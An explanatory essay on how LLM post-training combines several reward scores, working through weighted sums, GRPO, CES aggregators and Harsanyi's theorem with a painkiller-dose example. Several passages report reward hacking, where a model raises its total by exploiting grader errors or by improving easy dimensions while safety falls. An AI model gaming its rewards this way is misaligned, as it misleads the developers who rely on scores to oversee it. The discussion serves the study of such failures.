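# Summing reward dimensions in AI alignment, and the assumption that objectives are perfect substitutes

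## What it means to train a model on a sum of rewards

Large language models first learn to predict text and then go through post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure assigns each answer a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A single score rarely covers everything a developer cares about, so many developers now use several, such as one each for correctness, safety and brevity. The usual training algorithms still need one number per answer, so developers commonly multiply each score by a weight and add the results.

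Adding rewards makes the objectives what economists call perfect substitutes. A large enough gain on one always makes up for a loss on another, and the rate of exchange stays the same however low the second score has fallen. This is harmless for some pairs of objectives, but it may not be for clarity and safety.

When the same output receives several scores, each score is a *reward dimension*. The list of an output's scores is its *reward profile*, and the rule that turns a profile into the single number used in training is an *aggregator*. A training run that mixes maths problems with writing tasks has several reward dimensions only where a single answer receives more than one score.

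### Where the scores come from

The older source of rewards is human judgement. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a *reward model* to many thousands of such choices. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the standard formula, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If answers i and j have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the probability that a judge prefers i is

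P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison and a lead of two points to 88%, and it makes no difference whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

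Only differences between scores therefore have meaning. A reward of zero does not mean an answer is worthless, and the arbitrary constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. The size of a difference reflects how reliably people prefer one answer to another, which is not quite the same as how much better it is. For example, a trivial mistake that every annotator notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that half of them miss.

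A program can score tasks whose results are checkable. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the reference solution, run generated code, or test whether a reply obeys a formatting instruction. Many of these checks return only 0 or 1. For tasks that a program can't fully check, developers use another language model as a grader, often with a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. It has five hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artifacts and a different culture and period for each, and five softer principles about clarity and style. His rule of thumb is that preference data from humans are noisy but not very biased, while data from models have little noise but more bias. A model grader's mistakes therefore tend to push in one direction, and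 the model being trained can learn to follow them.

For an idea of how these sources mix in practice, take the post-training of LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, which Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*. The run covers four kinds of task. Maths and code answers each receive a correctness score and a length score. Answers to instruction-following prompts receive a rule-based score and a rubric score, and pieces of general writing receive three scores:

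- a rubric score, the weighted share of the criteria that a grader model finds satisfied;
- a reward-model score for overall quality, which the developers rescale linearly to run from 0 to 1;
- a length score, which is 1 up to the average length of the base model's own successful answers and then falls off quadratically.

The three writing scores have the same range but little else in common. A 0.5 on the rubric can mean that the answer failed half of the weighted criteria, while a 0.5 on length can mean that it was too long. A 0.5 from the reward model can mean only that the answer fell halfway along a rescaled preference scale. Nothing in how these scores are calculated makes a tenth of a point on one as important as a tenth of a point on another.

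### The weighted sum and its name

With n reward dimensions r₁ to rₙ and a weight for each, the total is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that multi-reward work generally adds up the rewards and gives the total to a standard algorithm. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) likewise describes reducing several objectives to one scalar, called scalarisation, as common practice. The weight on each reward is usually a non-negative constant that the developer picks before training.

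This aggregator is called the *utilitarian sum* because it resembles the utilitarian way of ranking states of society, which adds up everyone's welfare and counts the state with the larger total as better. In both cases only the total matters, not its distribution. A defense of either sum is likely to draw on the economist John Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of utilities from axioms of rational choice.

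The analogy to utilitarianism is loose, though. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, because it lets one person's gain cancel another's loss even though nobody experiences both. Most of his objection doesn't apply to summing rewards, since clarity and correctness are not people and have no claims of their own, and the same user often bears the loss and enjoys the gain. Part of it still applies, because a safety score may represent people outside the conversation whom an answer could harm, and they do have claims.

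Summing over reward dimensions is also harder to justify than summing over people, because the developer chooses how many dimensions there are, while a population has a given number of members who each count once. A developer who splits a clarity score into two, one for structure and one for wording, roughly doubles the weight of clarity unless she gives each score half the original weight.

### Three replies

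Suppose a user asks about the safe dose of a painkiller, and the model writes three replies, A, B and C. Each reply receives three scores from 0 to 1, for correctness, safety and clarity, and each score has a weight of 1.

| Reply | Correctness | Safety | Clarity | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.512 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
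| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

Reply A is decent in every respect. Replies B and C are flawless on correctness and clarity but leave out warnings that a careful pharmacist would give. Summing the scores puts C first and ties A with B. Multiplying them, or taking the lowest of each reply's three scores, puts A first.

Which ranking is right depends on what the scores mean. If 0.5 on safety means that a reply omits a routine reminder to read the leaflet, C may well deserve to win. If it means that some readers will take a dangerous dose, C should lose, however clear it is. The example also assumes that 0.8 on safety and 0.8 on clarity are comparable, which a developer cannot take for granted, as the LongCat-Flash rewards show.

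### What training does with the total

The aggregator matters because training pursues whatever number it produces. In the standard formulation, which Lambert sets out for a single reward, the goal is to find the model π that maximises

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward of the model's outputs. The second penalizes drift from the starting model π_ref, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In this case it is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the new and old models assign to the new model's own outputs. The penalty is needed because every reward only approximates what the developer wants, and a model trained to maximize it without restraint ends up exploiting its errors. A larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref and reduces the reward's influence.

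We can calculate exactly how much training on the sum favors C in a small case. Lu and Jiang use the known solution for an update with a KL penalty relative to the current model, in which each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β), where β is the penalty strength. Suppose the starting model produces only A, B and C, each a third of the time. With β = 0.1, the best model under the sum produces C about 58% of the time and A and B about 21% each. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.02, it produces C almost 99% of the time, even though C's score is only 0.1 higher than A's on a scale that runs to 3.

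No one can apply that formula to a real language model, which has far too many possible outputs, so algorithms work from samples. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers (typically more than the three used here), and the algorithm computes how each answer's total compares with the rest of its group:

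Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R₁…R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁…R_G).

This quantity is the *advantage*. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. Every token (word or word fragment) in an answer gets the same advantage. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the other answers in the group as the baseline.

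If the group is A, B and C, their sums give advantages of −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so the update favours C and discourages A and B equally. For the same replies and scores, using the minimum instead of the sum gives advantages of 1.12, −0.80 and −0.32, so A gains probability and C loses it.

Subtracting the group mean removes the arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry score. If the reward model for clarity adds 100 to every answer to a prompt, every total rises by 100 and the advantages do not change. If the rewards were multiplied instead of summed, the same shift could change a ranking, though it does not change the order of A, B and C. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall size of the differences, so totals of 2.4, 2.4 and 2.5 give the same advantages as totals of 0, 0 and 3. Lambert points out that this gives extra influence to prompts on which the answers hardly differ.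 A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason, but the model may then learn less from hard problems on which only one or two attempts succeed.

Without C in the group, A and B have equal totals, so both advantages are zero and the update does not reinforce the reply that scores 0.8 on safety over the one that scores 0.4.

### Preconditioning, collapse and aliasing

Developers often transform rewards before adding them, and these steps can be called *preconditioning*. Centring subtracts the average from a reward, and rescaling changes its spread. Decorrelating removes the overlap between rewards that rise and fall together. Curving bends a reward so that, for example, a gain from 0.4 to 0.5 counts for more than a gain from 0.9 to 1.0. Liu and colleagues normalise each reward separately within the group. Bai and colleagues first place each reward on a bell-curve scale to limit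 the effect of outliers, then apply *whitening*, a linear transformation that makes the rewards uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. (Lambert uses the word more loosely, for giving rewards or advantages zero mean and unit variance.) Liu's and Bai's methods both then add the transformed rewards and normalise the totals across all the answers in a training batch.

Some of these steps aim to reduce the risk of *collapse*, in which the score on one dimension falls to a level that would be unacceptable by itself while the total holds steady or rises. A model that moves from writing replies like A to writing replies like C gains 0.1 in total but loses 0.3 in safety. If a safety score of 0.5 would be reason enough to reject a model, safety has collapsed, but a developer who watches only the total sees progress. Lu and Jiang study a broader pattern they call cross-objective interference,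 in which some objectives improve while others get worse. When they trained a small model for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on maths problems, most of the methods they tried for combining these objectives improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy.

Some papers instead use "collapse" to mean *aliasing*, where different reward profiles receive the same total or the same training signal. Liu and colleagues use it this way for groups of two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, so that each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. Six pairs of totals are possible, ignoring order, but GRPO produces only two sets of advantages. The pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all become (−0.71, 0.71), even though an answer that passes both tests while the other fails both would seem to warrant a stronger update than one that passes a single test. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering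 and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use "reward-profile collapse" for cases where the sum hides which dimension earned the points. With equal weights, a correct but badly formatted solution and a well-formatted wrong one can get the same total.

Aliasing is a loss of information in the training signal, whereas the collapse of a dimension is a change in how the model behaves. Yuan and colleagues argue that aliasing can lead to collapse, because a model whose training signal does not separate correctness from formatting can raise its total by improving whichever is easier. But aliasing need not be harmful, since A and B should receive equal totals if they are equally good replies. It also isn't unique to sums, because the minimum gives many profiles the same value too. The minimum separates A from B, but it gives B the same value as a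 reply that scores 0.4 on everything.

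## The exchange rate between objectives that a sum sets

Picking the weights of a sum settles how much of one objective a developer will give up for another. Suppose two scores, rᵢ and rⱼ, change while the others stay put. The total stays the same if

wᵢ Δrᵢ + wⱼ Δrⱼ = 0, that is, if Δrᵢ = −(wⱼ/wᵢ) Δrⱼ.

In a weighted sum, it takes wⱼ/wᵢ units of rᵢ to offset a loss of one unit of rⱼ. This ratio is the *exchange rate*, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. With a weight of 3 on safety and 1 on clarity, a tenth of a point of safety is worth three tenths of a point of clarity. The rate is the same at every score because it depends only on the weights. On a graph with one score on each axis, all the profiles with a given total lie on a straight line (economists' indifference line), and the lines for other totals are parallel to it. The weights are usually constant, so the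 rate also stays fixed throughout training, though *SAW* (2026) proposes adjusting the weights during training.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) argues that a constant exchange rate has two drawbacks: improving a satisfactory score adds as much reward as improving an unacceptably low one, and several slightly positive scores can mask one very low score. Each term in a sum also adds to the reward regardless of the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a tool-using model, describes a reward with five terms: correctness, a bonus for grounding (roughly, whether the answer rests on evidence the model gathered), and penalties for cost, redundancy and excess actions. The model earned its grounding and efficiency points whether or not its answer was right.

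Raising the weight on the most important objective does not always make a balanced reply win. In the painkiller example, reply C (correctness 1.0, safety 0.5, clarity 1.0) beats reply A (0.8 on all three) when every weight is 1. If safety has weight w instead, A totals 1.6 + 0.8w and C totals 2 + 0.5w, so A beats C only if w is above 4/3. A third reply, D, repeats every warning on the leaflet, which makes the dose harder to find, and scores 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7. Its total is 1.4 + w, so A beats D only if w is below 1, and no value of w makes A beat both C and D.

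So if a developer thinks A is the best of these replies, no weight on safety will rank it first. Changing the other two weights doesn't help, because correctness and clarity have equal scores within each reply, so only their combined weight matters. She would give up a lot of clarity to raise safety to 0.8 but very little to raise it further, which is an ordinary preference that a constant exchange rate can't represent.

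### Sums, products and minimums as one family

Economists have a standard family of aggregators whose exchange rate can vary with the scores, called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

R = (a₁r₁^ρ + … + aₙrₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the scores are non-negative, the weights aₖ are positive and add up to 1, and ρ is a number no greater than 1. Differentiating with respect to two of the scores and taking the ratio gives the exchange rate:

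(aⱼ/aᵢ) · (rᵢ/rⱼ)^(1−ρ).

At ρ = 1 the last factor drops out and the formula becomes a weighted average, which ranks outputs exactly as a sum does. As ρ approaches 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas product, r₁^a₁ × … × rₙ^aₙ, and the exchange rate becomes proportional to rᵢ/rⱼ, so a gain in a score counts for more when that score is low. As ρ goes to minus infinity the formula becomes the minimum. The elasticity in the name is 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one good replaces another. It is infinite for a sum, one for a product and zero for a minimum.

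The table below shows the results for the four replies with equal weights. The last two columns show how much clarity one unit of safety is worth, for small changes from C and from D.

| Aggregator | A | B | C | D | Rate at C | Rate at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, same ranking as the sum (ρ = 1) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 1 | 1 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
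| Product (ρ → 0) | 0.800 | 0.737 | 0.794 | 0.788 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean (ρ = −1) | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.778 | 4 | 0.49 |
| Minimum (ρ → −∞) | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.700 | unlimited | 0 |

Reply A ranks first, ahead of both C and D, once ρ falls below about 0.15. No weighted sum can rank A above both. However, every member of the family other than the sum requires scores with a true zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack.

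*GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this family to decide how to combine the welfare of a user with the "welfare" of the language model, which includes things like answer quality and low use of computation. Zhu and colleagues want the result to be zero whenever either party gets nothing, which rules out every ρ above 0. In the painkiller example, a reply with perfect correctness and clarity but no safety still averages 0.667, and it gets 0.444 at ρ = 0.5. It gets 0 with a product or anything below it in the table. Zhu and colleagues choose the square root of the product of the two welfares.

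However, each of those welfares is itself a weighted sum. Answer quality has a weight of 0.5 in the user's welfare and 0.4 in the model's, and the remaining weight is on length, reasoning time and correct format. An answer with zero quality and full marks on everything else gives welfares of 0.5 and 0.6, for a combined score of √0.30, or about 0.55. An answer with perfect quality and zero on everything else scores √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.45. The product prevents one party from being ignored, but brevity can still make up for poor quality within each sum.

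### How far one score can fall

When no score can exceed 1, the other scores have limited room to rise, and this limits compensation. If every other score went to its maximum, the total would gain the sum over j ≠ i of wⱼ(1 − rⱼ). Dividing that by wᵢ gives the largest fall in rᵢ that leaves the total no lower than before. Dimension i can therefore go all the way to zero at no loss if

Σ_{j≠i} wⱼ(1 − rⱼ) ≥ wᵢ rᵢ.

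Correctness and clarity can each rise by 0.2 from their scores in reply A. With equal weights, these gains can offset a fall in safety of up to 0.4, from 0.8 to 0.4. Reply B has these scores, which is why it ties with A. Safety can fall further from a weaker reply that scores 0.5 on correctness, 0.8 on safety and 0.5 on clarity. Correctness and clarity can gain 1.0 between them, which is more than the 0.8 that safety can lose. A reply that scores 1 on correctness, 0 on safety and 1 on clarity then totals 2.0, compared with 1.8 for the weaker reply. Gains on the other objectives can therefore offset a larger loss of safety when a model still scores low on them.

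Doubling the weight on safety halves the permitted fall, so from A the safety score could drop only to 0.6. Adding reward dimensions increases the permitted fall. If all the weights are equal and every score is 0.8, five dimensions are enough for any one score to fall to zero without lowering the total, provided the others rise to 1. If every score is 0.9, it takes ten. A developer who adds scores for tone, formatting and length to an existing sum therefore weakens its protection of safety without changing the safety score. A sum does guarantee that every safe reply outranks every unsafe one in one case, when safety is pass-or-fail and its weight exceeds all the other weights combined.

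The sum sets how much added clarity makes up for a given loss of safety, but the model may have no way to gain clarity by giving up safety.

Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no ceiling, so the bound doesn't apply to them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reference response for each. One response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property. Another has a 99% chance on one and only 45% on the other. Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds, which add up to 4.39 in both cases (2.20 + 2.20 and 4.60 − 0.20), so training on the sum doesn't favour the balanced response. If the two judgements are independent, the balanced response beats both references 81% of the time, and the other response does so 45% of the time.

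By the same arithmetic, a rise from 90% to about 99.9% on helpfulness offsets a fall from 90% to 10% on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell a 99% response from a 99.9% one. If they are right, a gain on one property that is mostly noise can offset a large, real loss on the other.

### How training moves each average

The exchange rate shows which outputs a sum ranks higher, but not what happens to each score when a model trains on it. That depends also on which outputs the model already tends to produce. The ideal KL-penalised update reweights outputs by exp(R/β), so if E is an average over the model's current outputs and E⁺ an average after the update, then

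E⁺[rₖ] = E[rₖ exp(R/β)] / E[exp(R/β)].

For a small step, meaning a large β, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β. Substituting this and dropping terms in 1/β² gives

E⁺[rₖ] − E[rₖ] ≈ (E[rₖR] − E[rₖ]E[R]) / β = Cov(rₖ, R) / β.

The average of a reward rises if outputs with high totals tend to score high on that reward, and falls if they tend to score low. Lu and Jiang prove a version of this averaged over prompts, and they show that under mild conditions it carries over to the clipped updates that algorithms like GRPO use. Because R is a sum, the covariance splits up:

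Cov(rₖ, R) = wₖ Var(rₖ) + Σ_{j≠k} wⱼ Cov(rₖ, rⱼ).

Each reward in the sum pushes its own average up in proportion to its variance, and any reward negatively correlated with it pushes that average down.

Suppose safety has a standard deviation of 0.5, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is −0.6, and both have a weight of 1. The variance of safety is 0.25, and its covariance with helpfulness is −0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.30. The covariance of safety with the total is therefore 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, so average safety falls. The covariance of helpfulness with the total is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so average helpfulness rises. The average total rises by (0.70 − 0.05)/β = 0.65/β. It cannot fall, because the total's covariance with itself is a variance, which is never negative.

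Safety falls in this example even though the exchange rate is one to one and nobody has decided that safety matters less. Its scores vary less, so they affect which outputs get a high total less than helpfulness scores do. Safety would hold steady at a weight 1.2 times that of helpfulness and rise at higher weights. Above about 3.3 times, helpfulness would fall.

With A, B and C equally likely, the covariance of safety with the total is −0.0022. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts that average safety will drop by 0.022, and the exact drop is 0.024. But the covariance depends on the mix of outputs and can change sign as training alters that mix, as Lu and Jiang point out. Suppose the model initially also writes a bad reply, as often as each of the others, that scores 0.2 on everything. The covariance is then +0.12, because avoiding that reply improves all three scores. Safety rises early in training,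 then begins to fall once the bad reply has become rare and the remaining replies differ mainly in which scores they sacrifice for others.

A decline like this can also be hard to notice at first. Suppose a model writes A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time, and takes repeated steps with β = 1. Each step adds 0.1 to the log-odds of C. The first step lowers average safety by about 0.0003. After 46 steps, C makes up half of the output, and average safety is falling by about 0.0075 per step, roughly 25 times as fast as at the start.

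According to the formula, raising the weight on one reward while holding β and the other weights fixed never lowers that reward's average under the ideal update, whatever the step size. Real training runs don't always follow this pattern. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on language models trained to produce process models (formal descriptions of how work proceeds) using rewards that stressed different aspects of quality. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a baseline reward beat all three weighted variants on every aspect, including the ones the variants stressed. The weights had more effect on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but every variant improved pragmatic quality (how easy the result is to understand) at the expense of correct syntax, regardless of which aspect it stressed.

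One possible explanation is that training stopped well short of the ideal update. Another is that raising one weight often means lowering others, for instance when the weights must add up to 1. If a reward tends to rise along with the ones that lose weight, its average can go down. Lu and Jiang's experiments on interference between objectives also include declines that the covariance did not predict. The rule predicts the direction of the next step well, but it is a poor predictor of where a long run ends up.

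### Good prompts paying for bad ones

Training maximises an average over prompts as well as over answers, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E[R] = w₁E[r₁] + … + wₙE[rₙ].

Only the mean of each reward counts, so a high safety score on one prompt can offset a low one on another. If safety rises by 0.05 on ninety everyday prompts and falls by 0.4 on ten prompts about medication, average safety still rises by 0.005.

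*AETDICE* (2026), a paper on nonlinear multi-objective reinforcement learning, points out that the order of aggregating and averaging makes no difference with a linear aggregator. With any other aggregator, the two orders are different goals. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has an example in which one policy averages 1.5 per step on each of two objectives and another averages 1. The first policy looks better if one averages first, but its aggregated return is zero in every episode, so it loses if one aggregates first. Multiplying the objectives has a similar effect on a model that is perfectly safe but useless half the time and perfectly useful but unsafe the other half. It averages 0.5 on each objective, but every one of its answers scores zero.

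GRPO and similar algorithms combine the rewards for each answer into one score before averaging. Replacing the sum with a product or a minimum therefore limits how much a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another in the same answer. Gains on some prompts can still offset losses on others because the algorithm averages over prompts, so protecting each kind of prompt requires another method.

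Models trade performance on some prompts for performance on others because all prompts share the same parameters. The ideal update treats each prompt separately and has no need for such trades. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how this sharing can make a model worse on some prompts as it improves on others. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), which studies training on problems with checkable answers, average accuracy tended to rise while the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell. These results involve a single reward, so summing rewards didn't cause them, but they show that average performance can rise while performance on particular prompts falls.

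The same arithmetic affects safety limits that apply to an average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the problem "safety compensation". Each response has a safety cost, positive if the response is unsafe and negative if it is safe, and the usual constraint limits the average cost, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones. One experiment began with a model that met this limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint brought no improvement, while a constraint on each prompt and response reduced the number of unsafe responses.

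## When objectives can rightly be added

A sum represents a developer's preferences exactly if her exchange rate between objectives is constant, for example if she would accept the same trade of clarity for safety at every level of both. Economists and decision analysts have worked out the conditions under which preferences have this property, and a developer can check most of these conditions by asking herself about particular replies.

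### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding is the one that Harsanyi gave in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) to justify adding up people's welfare. It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. The main one, *independence*, requires that if lottery p is better than q, a coin toss between p and any third lottery is better than a coin toss between q and that third lottery.
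- The overall ranking, which combines everyone's interests, obeys the same axioms.
- If two lotteries are equally good for every person, they are equally good overall. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone who obeys the axioms ranks lotteries by the average of some numerical scale, her VNM utility. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, but her ranking fixes everything else about it. If Vₖ is the VNM utility of person k and V is the overall one, then Harsanyi's conclusion is that

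V = c + w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ

for some constant c and weights wₖ. A stronger third premise, that a lottery which is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall, makes the weights positive.

The proof is short. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same V₁ to Vₙ have the same V, so V is some function f of the individual utilities. Now mix two lotteries, playing one with probability α and the other with probability 1 − α. Every VNM utility of the mixture, including the overall one, is the weighted average of its values for the two ingredients. So if the ingredients have utility profiles u and v,

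f(αu + (1 − α)v) = αf(u) + (1 − α)f(v).

A function that preserves every weighted average in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

The theorem can be applied to training by replacing people with reward dimensions. A language model is then a lottery over answers. If each score is a VNM utility, Pareto indifference is a strong condition, because it requires two models with the same average on every dimension to be equally good. The earlier model's answers are either safe but useless or useful but unsafe. Suppose a second model writes a perfect answer half the time and an answer that is both unsafe and useless the other half. Both models average 0.5 on safety and 0.5 on usefulness. A developer who needs both qualities in the same answer will prefer the second model, so her preferences violate Pareto indifference and the theorem does not justify adding the scores.

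Coherence under risk doesn't by itself require a sum, though defenders of sums often appeal to it. A developer who multiplies each answer's scores and maximises the average product also obeys the expected utility axioms in her overall ranking. The only one of Harsanyi's premises she violates is Pareto indifference, so it must be the one that singles out the sum. That premise is open to dispute even when applied to people. As Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, anyone who values equality between people for its own sake has reason to reject Pareto principles for lotteries.

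The theorem also does not determine the weights. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, distinguish Harsanyi's result about weighted sums from his result about unweighted sums. The unweighted result requires comparisons between people and impartiality among them. Only the weighted result carries over to rewards, because there is no duty to be impartial between objectives such as clarity and safety.

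### Whether a score measures value

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that even if Harsanyi's theorem was sound, it did not establish utilitarianism. VNM utilities describe how someone ranks gambles, and Harsanyi gave no reason to think that they also measure how well off that person is. If welfare were the square of VNM utility, for instance, a sum of VNM utilities would be a sum of square roots of welfare, which favours the badly off. Harsanyi replied that refusing to call VNM utility welfare needlessly disguised a utilitarian position. Greaves largely agrees with Harsanyi, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't pick out one exact numerical scale, so VNM utility could supply the scale without contradicting anything.

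Her defence does not transfer well to rewards, because a rubric score already has an exact meaning. An answer that meets half of the weighted criteria scores 0.5, but it may not be halfway in value between an answer that scores 0 and one that scores 1. A developer can test this by comparing a model that always scores 0.7 on safety with one that scores 1.0 half the time and 0.4 the other half, all else being equal. If the developer prefers the steady model, the score is not a VNM utility, and adding it unchanged would misrepresent the developer's preferences even if they accept all of Harsanyi's premises.

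A defender of the sum can answer that diminishing value belongs inside each reward. The developer transforms the safety score so that its average ranks such gambles correctly, then adds the transformed scores. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) makes the corresponding point about Harsanyi's theorem: if a sum of curved utilities is the right aggregate, then the utilities were not VNM utilities before they were curved. This is a good reply, but it means the theorem only supports adding scores that are already on the right scale, and few raw rewards are.

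*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi to justify training reward models to reflect the average utility of a population of users, then shows that the usual Bradley-Terry fit can miss this target. Suppose 70% of users prefer reply 1 to reply 2 by one unit of utility, and 30% prefer reply 2 by ten units. Reply 1 is worse by 2.3 units on average, but it wins about 51% of comparisons by randomly drawn users, so the fitted model gives it the higher score. Once a user is nearly certain to choose reply 2, a stronger preference for it barely changes the data. The paper proposes a different loss function, which reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% in simulations. But this method relies on utilities being spread symmetrically around their average, and in this example it would also favor reply 1.

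### Comparable scales

Adding scores also requires that a unit of one be comparable with a unit of another. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda et al., 2025) collects results from social choice theory on which aggregators suit which kinds of comparison. It concerns people sharing water or roads, but the mathematics is the same for reward dimensions.

| Aggregator | Changes of scale that never alter its ranking | What must be comparable |
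|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adding a different constant to each score, or multiplying all scores by one factor | Units: a gain of 0.1 here against a gain of 0.1 there |
| Minimum | Applying the same increasing function to every score | Levels: 0.4 on safety against 0.4 on clarity |
| Product | Multiplying each score by its own positive factor | Nothing across scores, but each needs a true zero |

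With equal weights, replies A (0.8 on everything) and D (0.7 on correctness, 1.0 on safety, 0.7 on clarity) both total 2.4. If the developer reports clarity on a scale from 0 to 2 instead, A totals 3.2 and D totals 3.1, although neither reply has changed. Multiplying the scores ranks A first on either scale.

A weighted sum requires less comparability between objectives than the minimum does in one respect, because it can be used without knowing whether a given safety score is as bad as the same clarity score. It therefore suits Bradley-Terry scores, whose zero is arbitrary. Although these scores are all in log-odds, they don't share a unit of value, since a developer may care far more about winning a comparison on safety than on clarity. The developer has to account for that difference in the weights.

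### One reward for a whole policy

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. The theorem covers any goal that ranks *policies* (rules for choosing actions) by their expected returns on several rewards, J₁ to Jₙ. If a single *Markovian* reward, which depends only on the current state and action, gives the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. A goal that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum therefore can't be expressed as a single Markovian reward.

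Except in degenerate cases, no Markovian reward is equivalent to any of these four goals: raising the lowest of the returns, putting the returns in strict order of priority, meeting as many thresholds as possible, or maximising one return once another has reached a floor. The first goal, for example, is degenerate when one return is never higher than any other and so is always the minimum.

One policy averages 1 on safety and 0 on usefulness, and another averages 0 on safety and 1 on usefulness. A mixture that chooses between them by a fair coin toss averages 0.5 on each. A developer who wants the lower of the two averages to be as high as possible should prefer the mixture, because its lower average is 0.5 and each original policy's is 0. But the mixture's average on any single reward lies between those of the two policies, so no single reward can rank it above both.

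This result applies only when the reward must rank every policy correctly, which Skalse and Abate require because training seldom finds the best one. If the developer only needs a particular policy to rank first, some Markovian reward will achieve that, provided the policy is deterministic and doesn't depend on the past. The theorem also covers only goals defined on averages, so a developer can still train on each answer's lowest score, which is a different goal from raising the lowest average.

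Adding objectives with different time preferences causes another problem, which Pitis illustrates with an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day, with a discount factor of 0.5, so each day's delay halves its value. Work is worth 0.3 a day, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted values gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever and 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow. The best plan is to put off work for one day. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice and puts off work again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of these options.

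Pitis proves that no aggregate can avoid this in general while satisfying the expected utility axioms, Pareto indifference and *dynamic consistency*, which requires today's ranking of tomorrow's options to match tomorrow's. He also assumes that the objectives may have any time preferences and that each affects the aggregate. Two objectives are enough to show why. By Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregate is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ both today and tomorrow. If two of tomorrow's options differ only in V₂, by an amount d, the difference is worth w₂γ₂d today, where γ₂ is the second objective's discount factor. Dynamic consistency requires it to also be worth γw₂d, where γ is the aggregate's discount factor, so γ = γ₂. The same argument for the first objective gives γ = γ₁, so both can hold only if the two objectives have the same discount factor.

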